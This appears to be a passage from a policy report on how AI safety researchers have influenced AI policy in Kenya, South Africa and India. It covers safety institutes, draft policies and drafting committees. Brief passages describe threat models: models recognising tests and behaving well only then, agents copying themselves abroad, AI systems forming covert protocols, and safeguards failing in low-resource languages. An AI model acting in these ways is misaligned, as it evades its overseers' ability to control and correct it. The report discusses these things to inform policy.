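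Nobody on stage made this argument. Zach thanked Thigo and reminded the audience how to send in questions. Malonza turned to what Africans want from AI, and later summed up the panel's view as putting the short term first. Moderators seldom argue with an ambassador they have invited, and they had only an hour. Still, the two organisations exist largely because of severe AI risk, and at their own event they did not challenge a senior official who dismissed its most severe form.

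Thigo said that African scientists need access to AI models so that they can evaluate them, and that governments could then use the results to hold companies to account. As an example, he said that Kenyans are among the heaviest users of ChatGPT and use it most often for emotional advice, which it gives without understanding their circumstances. When Malonza asked about AI in critical infrastructure, Thigo suggested that governments write safety benchmarks and audits into their purchase contracts. He said companies dislike audits but want the business. He also opposed relying on a single supplier and wanted a local option in every purchase.

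ILINA's 2024 paper left open why a company in San Francisco would listen to a small market. Thigo said such companies respond more to market pressure than to regulation, and that a government has the most leverage just before it signs a contract. He thought African governments usually wasted this leverage because their negotiators knew too little. His team works on this, and he suggested that the groups consider writing guidebooks and negotiation tools for officials.

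The groups gained a senior official's public support for model access, local evaluation and safety terms in procurement, all close to the recommendations in ILINA's paper of the same month. They also got a suggestion for work that a ministry might use. The exchange currently counts as contact, step one on the scale. If Kenya's government formally took up the idea, it would count as invited work, step three.

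They lost their say over what "existential risk" means. Under Thigo's definition, an official can take existential risk to Africa very seriously and do nothing about loss of control over AI. This may matter less than it seems, because a laboratory with access to a model can test whether it helps with cyberattacks as well as whether it gives bad advice in Swahili. But someone has to request the cyberattack test. If a purchase contract requires only language and bias tests, the supplier has no reason to offer more, and Thigo had just told the audience that the other risks could be left to a few scientists.

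The exchange also had limited reach inside government. Thigo himself said that the colleagues who would have to write and enforce such contracts had not begun to think about safety.

### The draft policy and the proposed safety institute

On 30 June 2026, Kenya's cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to coordinate policy between ministries. The earlier committee had planned to finish that month. According to CIPIT, the new committee's tasks include innovation, productivity, public services, jobs, governance frameworks and safeguards. The ministry published the draft policy three weeks later. The public could comment from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*.

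Most of the draft policy is about what Kenya could build. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy is open for public feedback* describes a programme to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power, tax relief on AI chips, geothermal-powered data centres, and language technology in Kiswahili and other Kenyan languages. The draft would also set standards of care for the Kenyans who label data and moderate content for foreign AI companies.

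The draft goes further on safety than the strategy by proposing a Kenya AI Safety Institute. Techpoint Africa describes it as an independent technical centre for model testing, benchmarking, incident tracking and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), functions similar to those of Britain's institute. The Star (2026) describes a more modest institute that would check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before wide use. Both descriptions may be accurate, since red-teaming can serve either purpose. The institute's usefulness for frontier risk would depend on which work it did first.

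It is also unclear what counts as high risk. The draft sorts systems by their impact and gives particular attention to decisions about legal rights, health and public benefits. A hospital's diagnostic tool would clearly qualify, but a general-purpose model that could help someone attack the hospital's network might not, because its danger comes from its capabilities rather than from how a Kenyan buyer uses it.

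Two other provisions would help a frontier-risk group. Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at Bowmans, note that the draft covers foreign AI providers whose systems are used in Kenya or have "direct and foreseeable effects" there. The draft also calls for organisations to report and investigate AI failures, misuse, cybersecurity incidents and safety events. On paper, the first provision partly addresses ILINA's worry that domestic rules cannot reach developers abroad. But the policy would not be binding, so Kenya would still need a law and some way to enforce it against a company with no office in Nairobi.

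Techpoint Africa, the Bowmans lawyers and CIPIT do not mention loss of control in their accounts of the draft. At least one of them would probably have mentioned a proposal about it. The closest thing is a reference to safeguards against manipulative or deceptive AI systems, which Issaias and Khaoma place under user protection.

### Who commented, and whether anyone changed the text

The ministry's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026) asked for submissions on a template, with the exact wording of each proposed amendment and a reason for it. The two-week deadline was short for that kind of work, especially for a small group with no lawyer. The template could make influence easier to trace, because readers could compare each proposed amendment with the final policy if the ministry released the comments.

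CIPESA, a digital-rights organisation that works across eastern and southern Africa, sent comments on the draft policy, which Kambua summarises in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*. CIPESA wanted mandatory human-rights and gender impact assessments, stronger powers for the proposed AI council, protection for data workers, and more oversight of AI in elections. It also asked for a civil society seat on the steering committee, the top decision-making body in the draft. As far as the public evidence shows, CIPESA's access was limited to this written submission. Its main recommendations were about rights and accountability and did not include frontier risk.

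There is no known submission from ILINA or another frontier-risk group, but one may exist, because commenters emailed their forms to the ministry. If ILINA did not comment, it missed an unusually good opportunity, because the draft already included plans for a safety institute and ILINA had published detailed proposals on how to choose what such an institute should test.

The safety institute is also the part of the draft that the frontier-risk groups are most likely to have influenced. In a February paper, ILINA asked African governments to write evaluation requirements into their AI policies and laws. At the New Delhi roundtable the same month, the AI policy researcher Chinasa Okolo called for African safety institutes and better records of AI harm on the continent. Five months later, the Kenyan draft proposed an institute that would test models and track incidents. The answer to the first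 two questions of the test is therefore a partial yes, though neither request was submitted to the Kenyan committee.

The case fails on the third question, whether the idea could have come from elsewhere. Kenya had belonged to a network of such institutes for 20 months when the draft came out. Britain, the network's coordinator, was paying for the drafting. The committee also had at least one member working on AI safety. Any of these is a more likely source than a research paper or a panel discussion, so the institute does not count as step five for ILINA or anyone else in the room in New Delhi. The text is also only a draft and could still change.

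### Frontier risk at Daystar University

Kenya's ties with Britain also led to more direct discussion of frontier AI risk in Nairobi. In September 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reported on a meeting at Daystar University, a private university, where attendees heard the main findings of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kimaiyo names Carina Prunkl, the report's lead writer, among others. Emmanuel Kata, secretary of the ICT Security Directorate, represented the government, and the British High Commissioner spoke about the two countries' partnership on AI safety.

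The findings included the growing use of AI in cyberattacks and the ability of models to recognise a test, which matters to a country planning a testing institute. Kata said that AI threats were growing as fast as AI itself, and that governance and monitoring would encourage ethical use. These remarks were warmer than Thigo's in February, although they do not show that Kata accepted any particular severe risk. An ICT security office may be an easier audience because dealing with AI-assisted attacks is already part of its job.

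Kimaiyo names no frontier-risk group among the participants. A government-backed scientific report reached a Kenyan official through a university and a foreign embassy, without visible help from the local organisations that work on the subject. The report makes no policy recommendations, but a local group could have given the official a specific request.

Kata said the draft was at the validation stage and that public participation would begin after senior officials approved it, but the ministry's consultation had closed five weeks earlier. He may have meant a second round. The June deadline had passed without a final policy. Daystar's vice-chancellor, Laban Ayiro, asked for a structured process with informed participants, and warned that a hall full of people who knew nothing about AI would give only obvious answers.

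### The Senate bill

Parliament was meanwhile considering its own AI bill. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) records that Senator Karen Nyamu's bill was published on 19 February 2026, the day before the New Delhi roundtable, and had its first reading on 2 April. In its draft policy, the ministry promises an AI governance act but does not acknowledge that the Senate already had a bill, an omission CIPESA complained about.

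The bill would have created an AI commissioner with powers to register systems, audit them and investigate complaints. It followed the EU in sorting AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Gichana lists health, education, finance, security and agriculture among the sectors the bill treated as high-risk. Developers in those sectors would have had to assess their systems' risks and impact on human rights. A start-up with a crop-advice chatbot could therefore have faced some of the heaviest duties in the bill, even though the national strategy encourages such products.

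In October the Senate's ICT committee rejected the AI bill. According to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026), the senators objected to fines of up to five million shillings or a share of turnover, prison terms of up to two years, and compliance duties that could drive local developers out of a young market. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and wait for a national policy before legislating.

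The frontier-risk groups lose little if the Senate agrees. The bill's main categories were based on the sector where AI is used, and the most natural opening it gave these groups was an advisory committee on emerging risks. The senators' objection matters more, because they could also raise it against mandatory safety evaluations. Most Kenyan AI firms adapt models built by others, and few could afford to test one for dangerous capabilities. ILINA would have a better chance with a rule that required the model's developer to do this testing and Nairobi start-ups to do only lighter checks on their own products.

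The committee's recommendation also makes the unfinished policy, and the safety institute included in it, more important. Kihaki reports in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* that the government has no dedicated budget for AI. Unless that changes, the institute will have to compete for money with the computing, language and energy projects in the same draft policy.

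## Cape Town: a university hub, a nonprofit and their proposals for African institutions

Two organisations in Cape Town work on AI safety but define it differently. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, a university centre, counts election disinformation, job losses and online abuse of women as safety problems. AI Safety South Africa, a small nonprofit, trains people to research risks from advanced AI. South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy in April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later because its reference list contained invented sources. Neither organisation has a seat on the panel helping to rebuild the policy.

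### The Hub and the nonprofit

The University of Cape Town (UCT) launched the Hub on 28 September 2025 with the Global Center on AI Governance, which publishes an international index of how countries govern AI. Jonathan Shock, who later sat on the New Delhi panel with Kenya's technology envoy, leads the university's AI initiative and, through it, the Hub. According to *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025), Shock told the launch audience that global AI safety work had concentrated on existential risks. He considered these risks important but said researchers had paid far less attention to peace and security in African societies. He wanted urgent work on election disinformation, surveillance and the labour market.

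The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. It also plans honours courses in AI safety, red-teaming workshops, quarterly hackathons and a curriculum in "AI diplomacy" for African policymakers. The UCT AI Initiative offers governments rapid-response research, technical help at international AI safety meetings and support for African delegations. A ministry with only a few AI specialists might well find a quick answer more useful than a long report. The university does not name any government that has accepted the Initiative's offer.

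Julius names officials at the launch from Britain's technology department and Canada's International Development Research Centre, but no African officials. The British and Canadian governments fund the Hub. The Hub's documented contact with an African government is Shock's hour on stage in New Delhi, which is step one on the scale of access.

AI Safety South Africa co-hosted that event with ILINA, so it also reached step one. Leo Hyams runs the organisation, whose staff also include Charl Botha and Claude Formanek. Its main documented output is a three-month research fellowship that ended in April 2026, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The fellowship accepted about 1% of applicants. The ten fellows came from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India, Brazil and China, and their mentors worked at places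 such as Google DeepMind and MIT.

The fellows studied how AI agents behave towards one another and towards people. Omer Abead built a framework for testing whether an agent can identify when it may share private information with other agents. This could interest a health ministry, since a hospital's agent might one day have to deal with an insurer's. Akash Kundu worked on a game theory problem about agents that cooperate because they recognise that they are similar. It would be much harder to interest a minister in this. Other topics on offer included gradual disempowerment, which is much closer to loss of control than anything in Shock's launch speech. In this scenario, people lose influence step by step as AI takes over more of the economy and government.

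The UCT AI Initiative was a partner in the fellowship, and the fellows presented their work to more than 80 guests at the university.

### What the African agenda counts as safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which came out a month before the launch, is the fullest statement of the Hub's approach. Samuel Segun and Rachel Adams of the Global Center wrote it with 23 others from universities, think tanks and development organisations. Their co-authors included Shock and ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu.

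They define AI safety as the field that deals with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks and harms" of frontier models. But many of the harms they go on to discuss have little to do with frontier models. Police in Uganda, for example, already use facial recognition cameras, and could keep using them even if nobody built another frontier model.

The paper sorts risks into the three categories of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Malicious use covers surveillance, manipulation of public opinion, foreign influence, militarisation, cybercrime and abuse of women and girls. Malfunction covers unreliable and biased systems. Systemic risks are job losses and environmental damage, including the water that data centres use and the old hardware dumped at sites such as Agbogbloshie in Accra. Some of these harms have already happened. For example,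 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments intended to influence Ghana's presidential election.

Loss of control appears in a heading, together with militarisation and abuse, but the text under it is about autonomous drones, armed groups that might capture AI-enabled weapons, and private military companies such as Wagner. The concern is mostly that the wrong people will control the AI. A ministry that relied on the paper would prepare for stolen drones but not for an AI agent that nobody can stop. The paper also moves loss of control into the category of malicious use. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) note in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that the 2025 safety report treated it as a malfunction, like bias.

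Biological attacks are missing from the list, although the 2025 safety report included them. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes the paper's launch webinar, where Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI raised the subject. He had prompted an AI agent called Moremi Bio, running without safety guardrails, to design toxic substances, and he said the results showed that the world was not taking the danger seriously enough. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, a co-author of the paper, agreed that nobody could afford to neglect the subject and added that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some."

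### Eleven countries out of 41

Segun and colleagues report that 11 of 41 African states (26.8%) had some activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Center's own index, which covered 138 countries and 19 topics. A country needed evidence in only one of the index's three categories to count as active.

This is a low bar. The evidence for Kenya includes a passage in its digital masterplan saying that a future AI plan should make sure systems are safe before wide use. The index doesn't measure work on frontier risk, so a rule about the accuracy of medical software would presumably count as much as a test for dangerous capabilities.

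The figure is also old, because the index team stopped collecting data in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. Since then, the African Union has adopted its continental AI strategy, South Africa has published a policy framework, and Kenya has joined the network of safety institutes. The sample also left out at least a dozen African countries. The share of active states is probably higher now, but the number that could examine a frontier model is surely much smaller than 11.

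### The five-part plan

The paper proposes that African governments base their AI rules on human rights and teach the public about AI. It also proposes a continental AI safety institute, an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and advise governments. It would also try to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Segun and colleagues consider the lack of computing power a serious obstacle, since Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The shortage matters if the institute wants to run the largest open models itself, but much less if it queries models on the developers' own servers, which even a small group could afford to do.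 Finding staff would probably be harder. The plan doesn't include a budget or a host for the institute.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. In the plan, the language benchmarks would measure how well the early-warning system works, for instance whether it detects incitement spreading in Oromo. They could also test a model's safeguards. Wiaterek and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when somebody asked in Zulu. A team that had already hired Zulu speakers to test whether a model gives farmers correct advice could add a few hundred dangerous requests at little extra cost, and the education or agriculture ministry that paid for the language work would get both tests. This looks like the plan's best opening for work on frontier risk, although the paper does not propose such tests.

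The early-warning system would scan social media, messaging and radio in real time. Segun and colleagues write that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition, and such a leader could use the system to find critics. They want journalists and peace groups to receive the warnings too, but they don't say who would run the system.

The forum would, among other things, negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 African Union members, which would have more bargaining power together than any of them has alone. But it would meet once a year and make no purchases itself, so a company could ignore it as long as each ministry kept signing its own contracts.

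### The Africa AI Council

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo had proposed a quicker route in May 2025, in their brief for Brookings, an American think tank. They asked the new Africa AI Council to take on safety. Smart Africa, by then an alliance of 40 countries, had just initiated the Council, and a summit in Kigali had endorsed it the month before. The Council was founded for growth. Smart Africa's head, Lacina Koné, said that it would help the continent use AI to transform its economies, and Wiaterek and colleagues expected it to avoid heavy regulation.

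The Council would first convene a temporary working group of African experts to agree on a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings. The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check whether models in use met its safety standards and give governments research on how the risks might appear in their countries. Wiaterek and colleagues thought a regional body could start sooner than national ones, because other recommendations allowed 12 to 24 months or more for building national governance. Once countries had their own safety units, the task force would become a place for them to exchange methods.

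The first step is more specific than a continental institute and would cost less, since a dozen experts could begin work by video call. The brief is also much more direct about severe risk than the later, broader paper, which Wiaterek and Abungu also signed. The brief mentions loss of control, biological attacks and human extinction, and presents them as matters of security and sovereignty, which officials already care about. The later paper may be less direct because it had to make room for the subjects of all 25 authors.

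The brief has weaknesses. It describes Africa as excluded from the network of safety institutes, although Kenya had been a member for about six months. It suggests building the task force on existing centres, including ILINA, which Abungu coordinates. The task force could announce that a model had failed its standards, but any action would be up to each member state.

Three months later, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* still listed the task force as something people had called for and reported that the continent had no dedicated centre for AI safety research and policy.

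### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa's government then proposed a national safety institute. It had spent years preparing its AI policy, through a presidential commission on new technology, a national AI plan and an August 2024 framework that drew 32 submissions. The cabinet approved a full draft in March 2026, and the public could comment from 10 April to 10 June. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) sets out a vision typical of a development-focused ministry: "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa." The draft treats education, health and farming as the critical sectors.

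According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, the draft would have created seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission, an AI Insurance Superfund and the National AI Safety Institute. To justify a policy, the department cited job losses and risks to privacy and national security. It also said existing institutions could not handle bias, accountability for automated decisions and data protection. It planned to regulate unacceptable risks first, then high-risk uses, then the rest. Like Kenya's draft, this approach could miss dangerous general-purpose models.

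The department made "intergenerational equity" a central pillar of the draft, meaning that AI should serve the rights of future generations as well as the present one. This would have suited a frontier-risk group well, and it is close to the longtermism from which ILINA started. But the department connected the idea with sustainability, inclusion and human rights, so such a group would have had to argue that it also covers catastrophes.

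Nobody had much time to do so. News24 found that some of the draft's academic sources did not exist. TechCentral puts the number at six or more out of 67, and editors of three journals confirmed that they had never published the articles. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the failure had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility. He later told parliament that somebody had used generative AI irresponsibly during the drafting. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal became official on 12 June.

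In May, Malatsi appointed seven experts to review the next version. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg, chairs the panel. The other members are specialists in AI, digital policy, competition law, planning, cybersecurity and data privacy. Rosman told MyBroadband that the minister had contacted each member personally (*Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa*, 2026).

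None of the seven panel members comes from the Hub or AI Safety South Africa, but some have links to the same circle. Alison Gillwald works at Research ICT Africa, as Timcke does, and is an adjunct professor at UCT. Rosman directs the Wits MIND Institute, one of the centres on which Wiaterek and colleagues wanted to build their task force. Rosman said that the panel advises on the policy but does not write it, and that the department need not follow its recommendations. For Research ICT Africa, a seat on the panel counts as invited work, step three on the scale.

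Rosman wants the policy to protect people from harm, support growth and build national capability, according to Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel*. He sees the major risk as South Africans only consuming AI that others built for their own societies. In November, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* that Rosman also worries about job losses, which he said the policy could not yet fully address. Rosman knows the technology far better than most officials do, so his focus on dependence and jobs cannot be due to ignorance. A frontier-risk group would have to persuade him that severe risks deserve attention too.

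The department first aimed to publish the new draft in January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). By October, the date had moved to March at the earliest, Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Under the original timetable, rules for high-risk uses would have been in place during the 2026/27 budget year, which ends in March 2027. In late November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them on the new text, while the committee considered a proposal for a separate AI act, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

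It is therefore unclear whether the safety institute will survive. The Cape Town researchers also can't claim the original proposal as step five. They had asked for an African institute in a paper dated seven months before the cabinet approved the draft, but they wanted a continental one, and by then the department could have copied the idea from Britain, Japan or several other countries. The draft also no longer has any official standing.

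### What breadth buys and what it costs

The invented references are a good argument for a broad definition of AI safety. A chatbot that makes up sources is unreliable, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* includes unreliability in its list. The failure embarrassed a minister and delayed his policy by about a year. A group that treats reliability as part of AI safety could have immediately offered the department useful help, such as training for its drafters, without first having to explain why its work was relevant, as a group that works only on loss of control would have.

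So far, though, there is little evidence that the Hub's broad agenda has brought it closer to African governments. The agenda helped attract British and Canadian support, since officials from both countries praised it at the launch. But the Hub has only as much documented contact with African officials as AI Safety South Africa, and both had that contact through the same event. The minister himself chose the members of South Africa's panel, which suggests that personal standing mattered at least as much as how anyone defined safety.

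The loss of focus is easier to see. The paper's risk list has ten headings. If the proposed institute hired ten researchers and gave each of them one heading, one person would cover both militarisation and loss of control, which share a heading, and would probably spend the year on drones. Nobody would cover biological attacks. The paper also doesn't rank the risks by how many people they could harm. A ministry could pick two headings it was already working on, perhaps bias and jobs, and truthfully report progress on AI safety.

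A broad institute could avoid most of this if its founding text named a few severe risks and required tests for them. For example, whenever the government wanted to use a new general-purpose model, the text could require tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it resists shutdown. The language and reliability work would continue and would probably still take up most of the budget. The brief for the Africa AI Council suggests that Abungu and his colleagues can write for a growth-minded body without dropping the worst risks, so the later paper did not have to omit them to reach an audience.

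South Africans can propose such a clause when the next comment period opens. Under the notice for the withdrawn draft, commenting counted as consent to release the submission on request, unless the commenter objected on legal grounds. If the department keeps that rule, people will be able to request submissions and check who proposed what.

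## India: researchers on the committees that wrote the AI governance guidelines

In India, researchers helped write the national policy. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras in Chennai, chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. The guidelines list loss of control as one of six main categories of AI risk, and that list traces back to earlier papers by Amlan Mohanty, another committee member. India is therefore at both step four and step five on the scale of access. But neither man comes from a frontier-risk group, and Mohanty had argued that India did not yet need to regulate existential risk.

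### Two years of drafting

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up a subcommittee on AI governance on 9 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley Park summit. The subcommittee reported to the Principal Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and the cabinet. Ravindran headed it, according to *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a note from USISPF, a US-India business forum.

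In March 2024, while the subcommittee was working, the government briefly took a much stricter approach, telling companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. It withdrew the order after sharp criticism and issued another. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for Carnegie India, the American think tank's Indian centre, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) quote an official who blamed the order on another agency. They interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers and scholars and found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for now.

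The ministry then consulted on a safety institute. On 7 October 2024 it held a roundtable called "Ensuring AI Safety". Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, attended the roundtable.

The subcommittee's report came out in January 2025. It recommended a body to coordinate AI policy between ministries, a technical secretariat, a database of AI incidents and voluntary commitments from industry. Lexplosion's *MeitY invites public comments on AI Governance Guidelines* lists deepfakes, cybersecurity, intellectual property and bias as the main areas of the report's legal gap analysis, but not loss of control. The ministry first asked for comments by 27 January and later extended the deadline by a month.

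The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 it appointed a new committee to review them and write the final guidelines, which the ministry released on 5 November.

### Who sat on the committee

An annex to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* names 11 people, including staff who supported the work.

| Name | Affiliation in the annex |
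|---|---|
| Balaraman Ravindran (chair) | IIT Madras |
| Abhishek Singh | IT ministry |
| Debjani Ghosh | NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank |
| Kalika Bali | IndiaAI, the government's AI programme |
| Rahul Matthan | Trilegal, a law firm |
| Amlan Mohanty | NITI Aayog |
| Sharad Sharma | iSPIRT, a software-industry think tank |
| Kavita Bhatia | IT ministry and IndiaAI |
| Abhishek Aggarwal | IT ministry |
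| Avinash Agarwal | Department of Telecommunications |
| Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan | IndiaAI |

Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma had also served on the 2023 subcommittee. No member represented a digital-rights organisation or a frontier-risk group.

The annex does not mention Carnegie India, but Mohanty was a fellow there when he wrote the 2024 paper. In April 2025, three months before the committee began, he still described himself as a non-resident fellow. He was also an associate research fellow at CeRAI, Ravindran's centre. The Carnegie Endowment's *Amlan Mohanty* page records that he used to lead Google's public policy work in India and that he has since left Carnegie India, but it does not give the date he left. He may therefore still have been a fellow while he sat on the committee.

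Bali's entry is also incomplete or out of date. The annex lists her as an adviser to IndiaAI, while Mondaq's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* describes her as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. People qualified to draft such a text often have several employers, and nothing suggests that either member hid anything. But the annex omits that one had worked at the chairman's centre and that the other had ties to a company that sells frontier AI.

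### One list of risks in three documents

The list of risks appears first in the Carnegie India paper, then in a paper on industry self-regulation that Mohanty wrote for CeRAI, and finally in the guidelines.

| Carnegie India paper, November 2024 | CeRAI paper, April 2025 | Final guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | Malicious uses | Malicious uses |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Algorithmic discrimination | Bias and discrimination |
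| Transparency failures | Transparency failures | Transparency failures |
| Systemic risks | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| – | National security and public safety | National security |

Both papers came out before the ministry appointed the drafting committee, and the final text contains the list in the same order. The first two questions of the test for influence are therefore easy to answer.

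Part of the list came from the interim version of the international report on AI safety, which Mohanty and Sahu cite. They kept its categories of malicious use and systemic risks, and seem to have split its third category, malfunctions, into bias and loss of control. A committee in Delhi that had read only the international report could easily have arrived at these four of the six items.

But the committee is unlikely to have taken "transparency failures", its third category, from the report, because that is not one of the report's three types. The clearest evidence is that the committee says it based its categories on the available literature, and the note attached to the list cites only the Carnegie India paper. The addition of national security is weaker evidence, since any committee that included government officials might have thought of it.

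Other passages in the guidelines draw on Mohanty's work. In the CeRAI paper, he lists six ways to hold companies to voluntary promises, including transparency reports, peer monitoring and hearings before regulators or parliament. The guidelines list the same six and cite the paper. They also repeat his four kinds of incentive for companies (financial, regulatory, technical and reputational). They include all six examples from a Carnegie India table on how existing Indian laws cover harms from AI, and add a seventh on securities trading.

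This is step five, and the evidence is much better than for anything in Kenya or South Africa. But the test assumes that a group asks for something and an official decides whether to grant it, whereas Mohanty made the proposal as a researcher and then helped decide on it as a committee member. The chairman, Ravindran, also knew the argument already because he had commented on a draft of the CeRAI paper. The committee may have adopted the list because it was good, or because its author was a member and the list was ready. Carnegie India and CeRAI can both truthfully say that their work shaped national policy, but another think tank would have to get one of its own people appointed before it could use the same method.

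The notes also cite work by other members: papers by Ravindran and Agarwal, writing by Matthan, and material from Sharma's iSPIRT. The seven guiding principles, however, come from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which had published them for the financial sector that August.

### What "loss of control" means in the guidelines

A frontier-risk group would welcome the mention of loss of control in a national policy, but the drafters may mean something different by it. In the Carnegie India paper, Mohanty and Sahu use the phrase for autonomous systems that act without enough human oversight, while frontier-risk groups worry about a system that people can no longer switch off. The paper's example is a news story about a Spanish police algorithm that rated a woman as safe before her husband killed her. Oversight failed in that case, but the police could have ignored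 the algorithm or switched it off at any time.

Mohanty and Sahu put that worry in a separate category, "superintelligence", and recommended no new regulation for it because they saw no pressing need. Mohanty repeated the advice in April 2025, saying the risk was unclear and there was no tangible evidence of harm. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for a country with few specialists, but there would be no evidence of harm from an unprecedented catastrophe until it happened.

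The committee went further than either paper. In a passage on foresight, it warned that advanced AI systems may create covert protocols or work together in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control", and it called for monitoring standards, audit trails and human approval at critical points. In a separate section on loss of control, it cited a July 2025 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on how governments should prepare for such emergencies. The committee recommended that people be able to review or override an AI system's output before it does harm, and that systems too fast for this, such as those used in high-speed share trading, have automatic circuit breakers.

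None of the official texts in Kenya or South Africa is known to discuss the subject in this much detail. The measures also suit a development-focused ministry, because they apply to Indian power grids and stock exchanges rather than to training runs in California. Their weakness is that they depend on the people in charge noticing the problem in time. A circuit breaker stops a trading program that sells too fast, but it would do much less against an agent that had copied itself to a server abroad or one that behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

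The foresight passage appears in neither of Mohanty's papers, so somebody else may have written it or the committee may have taken it from RAND. No frontier-risk group is known to have asked for it in a submission. The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, did seem to have fast progress in mind. When commenting on the guidelines, he mentioned claims that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks, was "just two years away", according to TelecomLive's *Govt committee lays down guidelines for AI governance in India*.

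The Carnegie India paper listed AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons under national security. In the CeRAI paper, Mohanty argued for voluntary rules in general but said that these threats would probably require binding ones. The national security item in the final guidelines covers disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but not biological or chemical weapons. The committee copied much else from the two papers but left out this point, which was closer than anything else in either paper to what frontier-risk groups want.

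Loss of control nearly disappeared as well. The guidelines open with a ten-point overview, and many busy officials will read no further. It lists five of the six risk categories (malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and national security) but omits loss of control.

### How much of it binds anyone

Matthan (2025), in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, explained a week after the release that the guidelines contain the committee's recommendations and that the government will decide which to carry out. The committee thought India did not need a separate AI law at this stage. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and the committee advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary, contrary to the March 2024 order.

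The committee wants companies to start with voluntary measures, some of which could later become mandatory. It also wants a risk framework for India based on "empirical evidence of harm", and a national database of AI incidents to supply that evidence. This approach should work well for deepfakes, because police forces, women's groups and newspapers already have plenty of cases to report. By February 2026 the government had issued binding rules on AI-generated content, including a requirement for faster takedowns.

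The incident database works badly for frontier risk. The committee quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires that an AI system has led to some harm. If a laboratory in Bengaluru found that a new model would help a novice attack a water plant, and reported this before anyone tried, there would be no incident to record under that definition. The database would capture the finding only if the government widened the definition to include dangerous test results and near misses. A frontier-risk group could ask for that change, which would require few resources.

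### What the outside commenters asked for

The digital-rights organisations worked from outside the committees, through the consultation of early 2025. Their requests had little to do with frontier risk, but they are a useful comparison with what the committee members achieved.

The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, worried that industry would capture the proposed technical secretariat. It asked for a cap on the share of industry representatives, full disclosure of experts' affiliations and seats for civil society. The final text replaces the secretariat with a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and suggests members with backgrounds in frontier technology, engineering, law, public administration and national security. It sets no cap on the committee's industry representatives, does not require members to disclose their affiliations and reserves no seat for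 civil society. The panel it proposes for standards on labelling AI-generated content would also draw its members only from government, industry, universities and standards bodies.

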